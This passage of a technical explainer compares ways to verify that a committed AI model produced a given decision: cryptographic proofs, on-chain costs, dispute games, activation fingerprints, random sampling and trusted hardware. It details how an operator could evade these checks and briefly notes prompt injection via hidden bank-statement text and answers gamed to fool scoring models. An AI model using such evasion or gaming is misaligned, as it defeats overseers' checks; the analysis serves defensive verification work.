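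Sources also disagree about how much of an inference zkLLM proves. Solberg's comparison treats the 803 seconds as the time to prove a whole inference, while Gailly and colleagues say the system covers only particular components, such as softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. If they are right, proving a whole inference in 2024 would have taken even longer.

Dividing a proof into parts can save time. Sanjaya and colleagues noticed that zkGPT stops getting faster beyond 16 processor threads because the threads are waiting for memory. They split the model into groups of layers and the text into sections, then proved the parts in parallel. A shared commitment at each boundary ensures that the output of one part is the input of the next. The parallel method made proofs for GPT-2 up to 6.84 times faster.

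*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also proves each layer separately. The proofs are very short, about 83 KB in total for a 12-layer model. But Wang measured complete transformer blocks (the repeating units of a language model) only up to a width of 128, and GPT-2 has a width of 768. The figure of about 14 minutes for GPT-2 is a projection that assumes a GPU would speed up the main operation by a factor of 15 to 30.

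Solberg's measurements are more complete, covering all 64 layers of a model that people use. The proof for 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents at a public rental price of $2.50 an hour. It was 134.8 MiB, and a single processor core checked it in 18.8 seconds. The proof for 16,384 tokens took 397.5 seconds and cost 28 cents.

Across three combinations of text length and batch size, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model. For 4,096 tokens, proving took about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version of the model on a faster engine. The second comparison is more relevant to an operator deciding whether to offer proofs, because without them it could use the faster engine.

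In Solberg's comparison, Sable has a 40- to 64-fold advantage over zkLLM per parameter and token. Some of this comes from using a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and some from not hiding the weights. The improvement over two years is still large.

FlashProve shows that hiding the weights doesn't have to make proofs much slower. According to Solberg, its proving time per token and per parameter in use is similar to Sable's, although its proofs are zero-knowledge and only 18.8 MB. One GPU can prove a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick partly because the model uses only about 16 billion of its 400.7 billion parameters for each token. By default, each proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text. An optional mode covers every token of a stored answer, but it accepts tokens that were not the model's first choice.

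*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an overhead of 71 to 93 times for FlashProve, relative to the time an efficient GPU cluster needs to read the prompt, which is roughly in line with Sable's factor of 90. Song's own system, so far described only in a preprint by an independent researcher, works with ordinary floating-point models and proves random samples of the computation. Even with sampling, it took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce an 8 MiB proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so the method doesn't yet avoid heavy computation.

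The lender's cost depends on the kind of model it uses and how many decisions it proves. If it used a language model of Sable's size to read each application, at 4,096 tokens apiece, proving about a million decisions a day would cost around $67,000 daily and keep more than 1,100 GPUs running. By comparison, anchoring the log every nine seconds costs about $23 a day.

But the lender may not need a million proofs. Its anchored log already fixes the input and output of every decision, and the integer model gives the same result whenever it runs. The lender could therefore wait until an applicant complains, then produce a proof of that decision for 6.4 cents. The applicant could check it on a laptop without a blockchain, though the 134.8 MiB download is inconvenient. This wouldn't work for a contract that has to either pay or refuse right away.

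### Whether a contract can check the proof

A contract can only check a proof that somebody sends to it, and Ethereum charges for the data. Since an upgrade in May 2025, a transaction that consists mainly of data has paid 40 gas for almost every byte (zero bytes cost 10). A proof of 134.8 MiB has about 141 million bytes, so posting it takes

141 million × 40 ≈ 5.65 billion gas

At 60 million gas per block, this would fill 94 blocks, or nearly 19 minutes of Ethereum's entire capacity. Because transactions are limited in size, the lender would have to split the proof across at least 337 of them. At a steady gas price of 10 gwei, it would pay about 57 ether for a proof that cost 6.4 cents to produce.

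| Proof | Size | Gas to post it | Share of a 60-million-gas block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 5.65 billion | 94 blocks |
| FlashProve, one request | 18.8 MB | 752 million | 12.5 blocks |
| FlashProve-Next, 0.6-billion-parameter model | 8 MiB | 336 million | 5.6 blocks |
| NanoZK, 12 layers | 83 KB | 3.3 million | 5.5% |

Ethereum also offers cheaper temporary storage in units called blobs, but a contract can access only a commitment to a blob's contents, not the contents themselves.

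The contract would then have to run the verifier. For Sable, this means running a hash function called BLAKE3 about 4.2 million times, and Ethereum has no built-in operation for it. Each run performs 56 mixing steps, each with six additions and four XORs (a bitwise comparison), at 3 gas per operation. In a straightforward program, these operations alone would use 4.2 million × 56 × 10 × 3, or about 7 billion gas, and they are only part of the hash function. Processing several words at once could reduce this, but the verifier must also perform 11 million multiplications in the larger field.

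Even so, the proof saves a great deal of on-chain computation. Running the 32.5-billion-parameter model on-chain for 4,096 tokens would take about 10^15 gas, or nearly seven years of full blocks, at the same rate of 8 gas per parameter per token used for the smaller model.

NanoZK's proofs are short enough for a single transaction, but they are slow to check. Checking the proof for one attention layer of width 256 took 3.4 seconds on an ordinary processor, up from 0.013 seconds at a width of 16. The proofs also use the Pallas elliptic curve, which Ethereum's built-in operations don't support, so a contract would have to do the curve arithmetic with ordinary instructions, which would use far too much gas.

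The usual solution is recursive compression. A verifier is a program, so the prover can run it on the large proof and prove that the verifier accepted it. The second proof covers only the verifier's work, which is much less than the model's, so it can be smaller and take less computation to check. The prover can repeat this several times.

For the last step, developers often choose a pairing-based proof such as Groth16, which is only about 256 bytes long. Checking one takes four pairing operations, for which Ethereum charges 45,000 + 4 × 34,000 = 181,000 gas. The remaining steps usually bring the total to somewhat over 200,000 gas, or 0.3% of a block. Groth16 requires a setup in which someone generates secret numbers and must then delete them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs, as could anyone with a sufficiently large quantum computer.

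Solberg has built only the first part of a recursive version of Sable. This part proves the verifier's BLAKE3 computations and, at the measured speed, would add about 5.5 seconds to the proof for 4,096 tokens. The parts that would prove the arithmetic in the larger fields, connect the pieces and hide the weights do not exist yet. Solberg also plans to keep using hashes in the last layer. Hash-based proofs are typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes long, so a contract would probably still need a pairing-based proof on top.

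*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims to go further, with recursive proofs for a converted version of the DeepSeek language model that need no secret setup and stay the same size however large the model is. A contract needs proofs of constant size, but the gas cost also depends on how large the proofs are and which operations the check requires.

Contracts have checked proofs for smaller models. EZKL, an open-source toolkit, can generate an Ethereum contract that verifies its proofs. In Wang's tests, EZKL took 19.3 seconds to prove a small network layer of width 64, and the 26 KB proof would take about a million gas to post. At width 512, the proofs were more than 14 MB. In 2024, the start-up Modulus Labs announced that it had brought a proof for the language model GPT-2 XL onto Ethereum. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than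 the models EZKL handled in Wang's tests but small by current standards.

The lender's best use for on-chain proofs may therefore be to prove results from its simple twenty-weight scorecard. The contract could run the scorecard itself, but that would make the applicant's twenty facts public. With a zero-knowledge proof, the lender posts only a commitment to the facts and proves that the committed scorecard gives those facts a score of at least 650. The contract can then pay out the loan without revealing the applicant's income or debts.

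Even these small proofs would be too much for Ethereum if the lender posted one for every decision. At 700 decisions a minute and 200,000 gas each, they would use 140 million gas a minute, almost half of the network's capacity. Recursion helps here too, because one proof can show that the verifier accepted many others. The lender could combine the 140 decisions from each twelve-second slot into a single proof, and the check would use about 1,400 gas per decision. The contract would also have to read each application number and outcome, which adds a little gas per decision.

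## Re-running the model, spot checks and votes among models

A proof of inference takes as much work for an undisputed decision as for a disputed one. Optimistic verification avoids most of that work. The lender posts its result with a bond, and the contract accepts the result unless somebody challenges it within a set time. UMA's token holders settle challenges by voting because the questions they handle are about the outside world. A dispute over a model's score can have a definite answer, since anyone with the model and the input can recalculate it.

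### Narrowing a dispute to one step

*opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) describes how a contract can settle such a dispute without running the whole model. Suppose the lender posts a score of 580, and a challenger who runs the committed model on the same input gets 610. Both calculations started from the same state and ended in different ones, so they must have diverged at some step, and the contract needs to run only that step.

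The two sides find it by bisection. Each of them condenses the computer's memory after a given step into a Merkle root. If the calculation has 16 steps, the search might go like this:

1. The challenger posts its root for step 8. The lender has the same root, so the calculations diverge later.
2. The challenger posts its root for step 12. The lender has a different one, so they diverge between steps 8 and 12.
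3. They agree on step 10.
4. They disagree on step 11.

The error is therefore in step 11. The contract receives the few pieces of memory that this step uses, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the state both sides accepted after step 10. It runs the step, computes the new state root, and takes the bond of whichever side was wrong. A side that stops answering also loses the dispute.

A dispute over a calculation of n steps takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up, so four billion steps take 32. If the challenger posts seven intermediate roots per round instead of one, each round divides the range into eight parts, so 11 rounds are enough. That would explain the figure AgentChain's developers gave.

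Each step here is one instruction for a simple processor that the contract imitates. That processor can use at most 4 GB of memory, but the version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Conway and colleagues used takes about 26 GB. Conway and colleagues therefore divide the search into two phases. In the first, the two sides treat the model as a list of large operations, such as matrix multiplications, and run them on GPUs at normal speed to find the disputed one. In the second, they translate only that operation into processor instructions and continue the bisection.

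*Game of Coding* (2026) gives a simpler example with a function of four layers. If both sides agree on the output of layer 2 but disagree on the output of layer 3, the blockchain runs only layer 3. This works if a single layer is light enough to run on-chain, but a layer of a large language model is too heavy.

### What a challenger needs

Conway and colleagues assume that at least one honest party checks each result, which is a weaker assumption than the honest majority an oracle committee needs. If each of ten independent checkers has a 50% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all ten are dishonest is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But ten checkers that the lender pays probably aren't independent.

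An honest checker also needs the weights and the input. The commitments on the chain don't contain them, so a lender that withholds either one can stop anyone from proving it wrong. If the lender keeps its model secret, as most lenders would, the refused applicant can't challenge the result, but a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy could. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) raises a similar privacy objection, that a dispute requires the full record of the run, including the user's prompt and the model's intermediate results.

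The same paper describes the delay as a drawback, because other contracts may need a final result immediately. If the lender's contract allows 24 hours for challenges, every borrower waits at least a day for her money. Dishonest challengers could prolong the wait with repeated baseless disputes, although they would lose a bond each time. A challenger must also get its messages onto the chain before the deadline.

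### Why honest runs can differ

An honest lender could lose its bond because the challenger's computer rounded differently. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the language model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times on the same software. The model gave 80 different answers, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

The cause is rounding, which depends on the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and that order depends on how busy the GPU is. The lender's server might handle an application alongside sixty others at 3 p.m. and alone at 3 a.m. Some large models also send each token to only a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, and which experts have room can depend on other customers' requests at that moment. Results also vary between chips and software versions.

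These differences are tiny, but they can change the result when two options score almost the same. If the model scores "approve" at 14.20001 and "refuse" at 14.20000, a different order of addition can put "refuse" ahead.

opML avoids the problem mainly by converting the model to fixed-point numbers, as Sable does with integers, at the price of a small loss of accuracy. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, keep floating-point numbers and fix the order instead. Their system, developed at the company Gensyn, has a client give the same job to two or more providers. If the results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to a single operation. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest.

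To make honest providers agree to the last digit, Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. RepOps lets the GPU calculate many entries at once but always adds up the terms of each one in the same order:

```
for each row i and column j, in any order:
    sum = 0
    for k = 1 to K, always in this order:
        sum = sum + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
    C[i][j] = sum
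```

RepOps slows a model down because it makes less use of the GPU's ability to work in parallel. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 98% longer to run on an A100 GPU. A 1-billion-parameter version took 58% longer on an A100 with less memory and 218% longer on the smaller T4. If two providers each take twice as long, together they use about four times as much GPU time as one ordinary run.

Arun and colleagues compared re-running with cryptographic proofs that took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the model itself. That figure is out of date, since Sable's proofs take about 90 times as much, but re-running still takes much less computation. RepOps has so far worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, whereas operators usually run large models at lower precision on several GPUs. The referee was also not yet a smart contract, partly because the EVM has no floating-point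 arithmetic.

GPU programs whose results don't depend on the batch size can also make runs identical if everyone uses the same chip and software, according to Karvonen and colleagues. A regulator could require its auditor to copy the lender's setup, but that would be harder to arrange with many providers.

### Tolerances and fingerprints

A checker can also accept small differences and look for large ones. This mainly helps customers who buy answers from a company that runs somebody else's model, since that company can save money by running a cheaper version. A company can also run a model incorrectly by accident. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and went undetected for weeks.

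*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fingerprints the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations of the last hidden layer, because rounding affects large values least. It then encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and counts how many of the 128 values have a different exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. The check fails if more than 38 exponents differ.

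In Ong and colleagues' tests, honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatches out of 128 values. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and running a different model changed nearly all the values.

Checking is faster than generating because the checker can process the whole text at once instead of token by token. Karvonen and colleagues say it is usually three to five times faster, while *INTELLECT-2* (2025) says that TOPLOC checks can be up to 100 times faster. That project trained a language model using text generated on computers it didn't control. A validator used TOPLOC to check random batches of the text without announcing which. The project rewarded valid batches and penalized invalid ones.

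This kind of fingerprint has a serious gap because it doesn't show that the model wrote the text. The lender could write "refuse" itself, run that text through the committed model, and record genuine activations. The checker would find a perfect match, because the fingerprint only shows what the model computes when it reads the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a small model writes the answer and the large one only reads it.

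Karvonen and colleagues' method Token-DiFR checks the choice of each token as well. Language-model software usually adds random noise to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always pick the same token, and in tests over 98% of tokens matched. When the tokens differ, the checker subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for its own. A difference of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, but a difference of 5 is suspicious. The checker averages these differences over many tokens. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and has the same gap as TOPLOC.

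*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which the user adds three tokens with known correct outputs to the prompt. The user encrypts the prompt so that the provider can still run the model on it but can't tell which tokens are the test. With a 100-token prompt, the provider would guess all three positions correctly about once in 177,000 attempts. But the encryption adds a large amount of computation.

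| Method | Result in its developers' tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | No false alarms and no missed changes of model, prompt or tested precision | Text from another source; slight retraining; some reductions in precision |
| Activation-DiFR | Almost perfect detection of weights cut to 4 bits, from 2 tokens | Text from another source |
| Token-DiFR | Almost perfect detection of weights cut to 4 bits, from 300 tokens | Very small changes, especially when honest providers use different GPUs |
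| Hidden test tokens | Differences of up to 10.9 for honest runs and at least 471 for altered models | A provider that skips a few tokens of the prompt |

TOPLOC has a perfect record only on the changes its developers tested. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses small reductions in precision, and Ong and colleagues had warned that 8-bit and 16-bit runs are hard to tell apart.

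Karvonen and colleagues set their detectors to allow 1% false alarms. If such a detector checked a million honest decisions a day separately, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. A score of 580 is only a token or so long, so Token-DiFR could test the lender's decisions in bulk but would provide little evidence about any one applicant's decision. If "approve" and "refuse" were almost tied, the lender could choose either and stay within the tolerance.

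### Proving random parts of a run

A prover can also commit to the whole computation and then prove only a few parts of it, which the verifier picks at random. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this for single neurons, the units that make up a neural network's layers. A neuron's activation is

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

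where the a_i are activations from the layer before, the w_ij are weights, and φ is a fixed function. The provider puts all the activations of a run into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier picks a random output neuron and asks for its activation, along with the activations and weights that feed into it. If the equation holds, the verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

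Checking unconnected neurons worked poorly because two models with different outputs often differ noticeably only in their late layers. A full path always includes those layers and ends at the real input. Checking full paths cuts the provider's time from minutes to milliseconds compared with full proofs, but its proofs are somewhat larger and reveal parts of the model.

In tests with image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, the method always detected a model that behaved very differently. This would help against what Anchuri and colleagues call fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model for its customers and an unbiased one for the audit. An auditor could pick real decisions from the lender's log and test whether the committed model made them.

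A lender that runs the right model but tampers with one result is harder to catch. If it changes one neuron's value in a layer of 4,096 and calculates everything afterwards correctly, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron. Several natural ways of forging a run failed in experiments by Anchuri and colleagues, but the researchers leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

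Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, apply full cryptographic proofs to randomly chosen parts of a run. They divided Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, into 163 chunks, committed to the values that pass between them, and proved the first chunk, the last chunk and three random ones. Proving these five chunks took 1,259 seconds on a machine with 2 TB of memory, and verification took 46.3 seconds. The proof is 4.34 MiB and would still fill about three Ethereum blocks.

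If exactly one of the other 161 chunks is false, the chance of selecting it is 3/161, or 1.9%. More generally, if b of them are false and the verifier selects s, the chance of missing all the false ones is

C(161 − b, s) / C(161, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. With 20 random chunks, the chance of finding a single false one rises to 12.4%. With eight false chunks it is about 66%.

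The sample is therefore good at detecting a lender that saves money by running a cheaper model, since every chunk that uses the wrong weights is false. But a lender that wants to refuse one applicant can alter the values at one point and run the rest honestly. This leaves a single false chunk, which the check misses 98% of the time.

If a Fiat–Shamir hash of the commitments determines the sample, the lender can also keep changing a detail until the sample misses the fraud. For the small model GPT-2, Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. Even if 99% of samples would expose the fraud, the lender would need only about 100 attempts on average, which would take 1.25 seconds.

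To prevent this, someone outside the lender's control has to record a single commitment for each request and supply a random number afterwards. Lim and Yong leave that service to others. A smart contract could do this, because it can accept only one commitment per application number and take the random number from a later public draw. This works only if the lender cannot get a second draw by submitting the same application under a new number.

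### How many checks, and how large a bond

An auditor can also choose whole decisions at random and check each one completely. If a fraction f of the decisions are fake, the chance that n checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are faked, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. That chance is nearly the same whether the lender makes a hundred thousand decisions or a million. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per proof, 300 checks would cost about $19 a day, compared with about $67,000 for proving all 1,048,576 of the lender's daily decisions.

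Rare fakes are much harder to find. If the lender fakes only ten of its million decisions, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding any of them. The applicant's refusal has a 0.03% chance of being picked, so she should be able to request a check of her own case. The auditor also has to draw the sample after the lender has anchored its log, and the sample can't include the sixty refusals that never reached the log.

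A bond can make up for infrequent checks. Suppose a fake decision gains the lender 1, and the auditor checks each decision with a probability of 1%. If the auditor finds the fake, the lender loses its bond S and gains nothing. Cheating then doesn't pay if

0.99 × 1 < 0.01 × S

so the bond must exceed 99. With a 10% chance of a check, it would only have to exceed 9.

This calculation covers one decision, and a lender that posts one bond for a whole day can still profit from faking many. If it fakes 10,000 decisions, the auditor will find about 100 of them and will almost certainly catch the lender. The lender loses its bond of 99 and the gains from those 100 decisions, but it keeps about 9,900 from the rest. To deter this, either the bond has to grow with the number of decisions the lender can make before anyone stops it, or a lender that is caught has to repay everything it gained.

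### Why checkers may stop checking

These numbers hold only if somebody does the checking. In an open system, checkers earn money by catching cheats, so if nobody cheats, they pay for computation and earn nothing. Sooner or later they stop checking and cheating becomes safe again, a problem called the verifier's dilemma.

Conway and colleagues analyse it as a game. Let c be the cost of a check, R the reward for catching a fake, and L the checker's own loss from a fake that nobody catches. Checking pays only if the share of fake results is greater than

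c / (R + L)

They estimate c at 0.1 cents for a 1,000-token answer from GPT-3.5. If R and L together are $10, checking is profitable only when more than one result in 10,000 is fake. A lender that makes a million decisions a day could fake almost 100 of them without making it profitable for anyone to check.

In the game's equilibrium, the lender cheats at this rate and the checkers check with probability (g + c) / (g + S), where g is the lender's gain from a fake. With a gain of 1, a bond of 99 and a negligible cost, the probability of checking is 1%, as in the calculation above. The bond isn't in the formula for how often the lender cheats, so a larger bond leads to less checking and just as much cheating, unless some of it goes to the checker as a larger reward.

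opML's answer is to test whether the checkers are paying attention. The lender first posts only a hash of its result. Each checker combines its own address with the result it has calculated, hashes them, and must respond if the hash falls below a set threshold. A checker that hasn't run the model doesn't know whether it has to respond, and it pays a fine if it should have and didn't. Checking is worthwhile if the probability of having to respond, multiplied by the fine, is greater than c. Conway and colleagues suggest a probability of 0.1% and a fine of $1. That comes to exactly 0.1 cents, so the fine would have to be slightly higher. They put the extra cost at about 0.2 cents per result.

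This would need a change to work for credit scores. The lender's hash covers its public address and the result, so if the result is just a score, a lazy checker can hash the address with every possible score until one matches. Adding a secret random number to the hash would prevent that, but it wouldn't stop one checker from running the model and selling the answer to the others.

A lender with a regulator would find it simpler to pay an auditor a fixed fee for 300 checks a day, whether or not the auditor finds anything. The regulator could occasionally insert a false result to see if the auditor notices.

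### Asking several models

Re-running the committed model on several computers tests claim 3, and any computer that gets a different score has made an error or used a different setup. Different models asked whether the applicant deserves a loan, however, can each follow their own instructions correctly and still disagree. Their vote is an opinion on whether the decision was sound, which belongs to claim 6, and it can't show whether the committed model gave her 580.

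Such opinions can still be useful to a contract when no calculation can settle the question. Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, describe their company's network of AI models, which answer a question and then judge each other's answers in pairs. The network gives each answer a quality score π, chosen to fit the formula

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

so an answer with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in 75% of comparisons. Models with a better record have more influence on the ranking.

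On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this ranking chose the right answer 85.90% of the time, compared with 68.69% for a simple majority vote among the same models. So on at least 17% of the questions, some model had the right answer but was outvoted. These are the company's own results on exam questions with known answers, whereas a disputed contract may have no agreed answer. A model's reputation also depends partly on agreeing with the others, so a model can be penalized for being the only one that is right, as a token holder can be in UMA's vote.

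In the tests by Chainlink and by Wen and colleagues, systems built around one model gave the official answer to as many as about 90% of Polymarket questions, slightly better than the ranking did on science questions. Whether a panel would do much better depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If five models are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if half of each model's errors come from questions that mislead all five, perhaps because the models learned from the same web pages, the majority is wrong about 5.1% of the time. Adding more models of the same kind can't bring that below 5%.

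Some systems replace the panel with one small model that scores the quality of each answer. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* warns that a provider can learn what earns high scores and produce nonsense that gets them. Larin and colleagues, who have a competing product to sell, cite tests in which such scoring models were less than 70% accurate.

The lender could have a panel of models review refusals and send the doubtful ones to an employee. The panel might flag two applicants with the same income and debts but different scores, which re-running the lender's model would never reveal. But the panel would use the same file as the lender's model, including any debt figure that the credit bureau got wrong.

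## Attestation by trusted hardware

Checking a score by re-running the model means paying for a second run, which may round differently even if it is honest. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the kind of isolated hardware that Town Crier uses to read websites, needs only the first run. It is designed to prevent even the machine's operating system from reading or altering what happens inside it. If the TEE's signed attestation of its code is genuine and covers the right things, it supports claim 3, that the committed model gave this output on this input.

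### From loaded code to a signed score

Suppose the lender runs its model in a TEE on a server with a GPU. The procedure might look like this:

1. The server loads the lender's software into the TEE, and the processor hashes it. Developers call this hash the measurement.
2. The software generates a new pair of keys inside the TEE. The secret key never leaves.
3. The processor puts the measurement and a hash of the new public key into a report and signs it with its own key, which its maker has certified. The GPU signs a similar report. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses the GPU's key into the chip, and no software can read it.
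4. A user or a contract follows the certificates from the processor's key up to the maker's published root key, then compares the measurement with the expected one.
5. For each application, the software runs the model and signs the application number, a hash of the input, and the score with the key from step 2.

The attestation usually happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay individual decisions. The key from step 2 ties later scores to that attestation. Without the key, the attestation would show only that the right software had started on some machine, and the lender could attach it to any score.

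A contract can also check attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that checking an Intel attestation on-chain takes 4 to 5 million gas. Checking one from Amazon's Nitro system takes about 63 million, more than an Ethereum block allows. But the contract needs to check the attestation only once. It can then store the public key and use it to check an ordinary signature for each score, at about 3,000 gas each.

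### What the measurement has to cover

A language model server often starts its software first and then loads the weights from a separate file. If the measurement covers only the software, the lender can load any weights and still get the same attestation. To prevent this, the software could contain the hash of the committed weights and reject any file that doesn't match. It could also hash the file it loads and include that hash in every signed score, so the applicant can compare it with the hash the lender posted on the blockchain.

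The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before each input, must also be measured. Otherwise, the lender would still get a valid attestation if it ran the right weights with a prompt to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. The code that prepares the input must be measured too, since it could double an applicant's debts before they reach the model.

The measurement is a hash, so somebody has to know which software it identifies. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, an auditor can read it, compile it and compare the hashes. Cloud companies don't always make this possible. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google publishes the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines but not its source code. Microsoft publishes the source code of a similar component but offers no way to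 confirm that the running program came from it. Every update also changes the measurement, so somebody has to approve the new one.

Even with everything measured, the lender can choose how often to run the model. If "approve" and "refuse" are almost tied, the lender could submit the same application in different batches until rounding produces the answer it wants, and every answer would have a genuine signature. The software could reject repeat applications, but Allen and colleagues warn that an operator can interrupt a TEE and return it to an earlier state, which would erase its record of the first run. Fixing the random seed and the order of additions is safer, because every run then gives the same score.

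The signature also covers whatever input the lender supplied, even if it is false. To close this gap, Allen and colleagues sketch a design in which an oracle brings the applicant's documents into the TEE directly from other institutions' websites, and the bank sees only the decision. This would support claims 3 and 4 together. It would also help against a trick they illustrate, in which hidden text in a bank statement makes the model misread the balance.

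### What it costs on current GPUs

A TEE slows down communication more than arithmetic, because commands and data travel between the processor and the GPU in encrypted form. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that each command took about 12 microseconds longer on a B200 GPU. In one test, a program that sent about 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long in the TEE as outside it. When the program bundled each step's commands into one, it took only 4% longer.

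Software settings make a large difference. Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 30 to 40% with standard software and 1 to 3% with a well-configured system. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but NVIDIA's own figures for the newer B300 are similar, at 1 to 7.5%.

Results for the older H100 vary more. Allen and colleagues cite losses of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. A larger model does more arithmetic per command, so the fixed delay matters less. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8%, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports similar results on the H200.

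Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on a machine in Google's cloud. Two models lost 15% and 17% of their normal speed, which is the more usual way to calculate the loss. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed.

| GPU | Source | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
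| H100 | Allen and colleagues | Llama, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Under 7%; near zero |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 15% (1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second) |
| H100 | Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% (994 to 820 tokens per second) |
| B200 | Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | About 1.5% on four GPUs, 3% on eight |
| B300 | NVIDIA | Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 1–7.5% |

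The larger model lost more in Wang and colleagues' test, perhaps because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They suggest starting with 15 to 25% extra capacity.

Even a 25% overhead is small compared with the cost of a cryptographic proof. If proving a million decisions a day costs $67,000 and takes about 90 times as long as running the model, running the model costs roughly $750, and the TEE would add less than $200.

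### Where a lender can get it

Allen and colleagues list NEAR AI Cloud, RedPill, Venice, Tinfoil and Chutes among the production services that offer inference in TEEs. Microsoft's Azure has a preview version, and Anthropic has published a design.

The largest AI companies don't yet offer attestation to ordinary customers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined vendors' documentation from May 2026. Google and Amazon rented out protected machines, but customers who called a model through Vertex AI or Bedrock, the two companies' model services, got no attestation with the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no option for attestation. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology and thinks vendors could provide attestation within two to three years if a regulator required it. For now, a lender that wants attested decisions has to run its own model or an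 open one on a protected machine, or use one of the smaller services that offer attestation.

### Who has to be trusted

The applicant first has to trust the chip's maker, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA certify the keys that sign their chips' attestations. Allen and colleagues point out that nothing in the protocol would stop a maker from working with a spy agency to certify a fake TEE.

She also relies on the services that check the evidence, unless she checks it herself. Intel runs one that verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, which compares it with a list of known good values. An attacker who controlled either service could approve software that should have failed.

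The chip and its firmware must also be free of serious bugs. Allen and colleagues give the example of the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in Intel processors that let attackers steal secrets and forge attestations using software alone. Makers can often fix such flaws with an update.

Physical access is harder to defend against. In September and October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to forge attestations that passed the standard checks. The October research covered current server processors from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that it also undermined the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the processor's TEE.

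Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) names three affected generations of its Xeon processors and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigations. This is consistent with Allen and colleagues' explanation that makers gave up some resistance to physical attacks so that TEEs could protect terabytes of memory at low cost. Customers may expect more, though. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid still included people with physical access among those the technology keeps out, although they didn't test its security.

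The attacks changed who could join blockchain networks that rely on TEEs. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, every network that published a response either already vetted its operators by other means or began to do so.

### Who holds the machine

A standard attestation identifies the chip and the software but not where they are. The same post explains that an attestation from one of Google's ordinary protected machines doesn't include a statement from Google that it controls the hardware, so the same firmware on a suitable server in someone's basement would produce an attestation that looks the same.

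Azure and Amazon add their own signatures, which show that the machine is theirs. (Amazon's Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against an Amazon employee with physical access.) Intel has specified a way for any hosting company to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, but the tools were not available when the post appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud instead sends people to confirm where a machine is.

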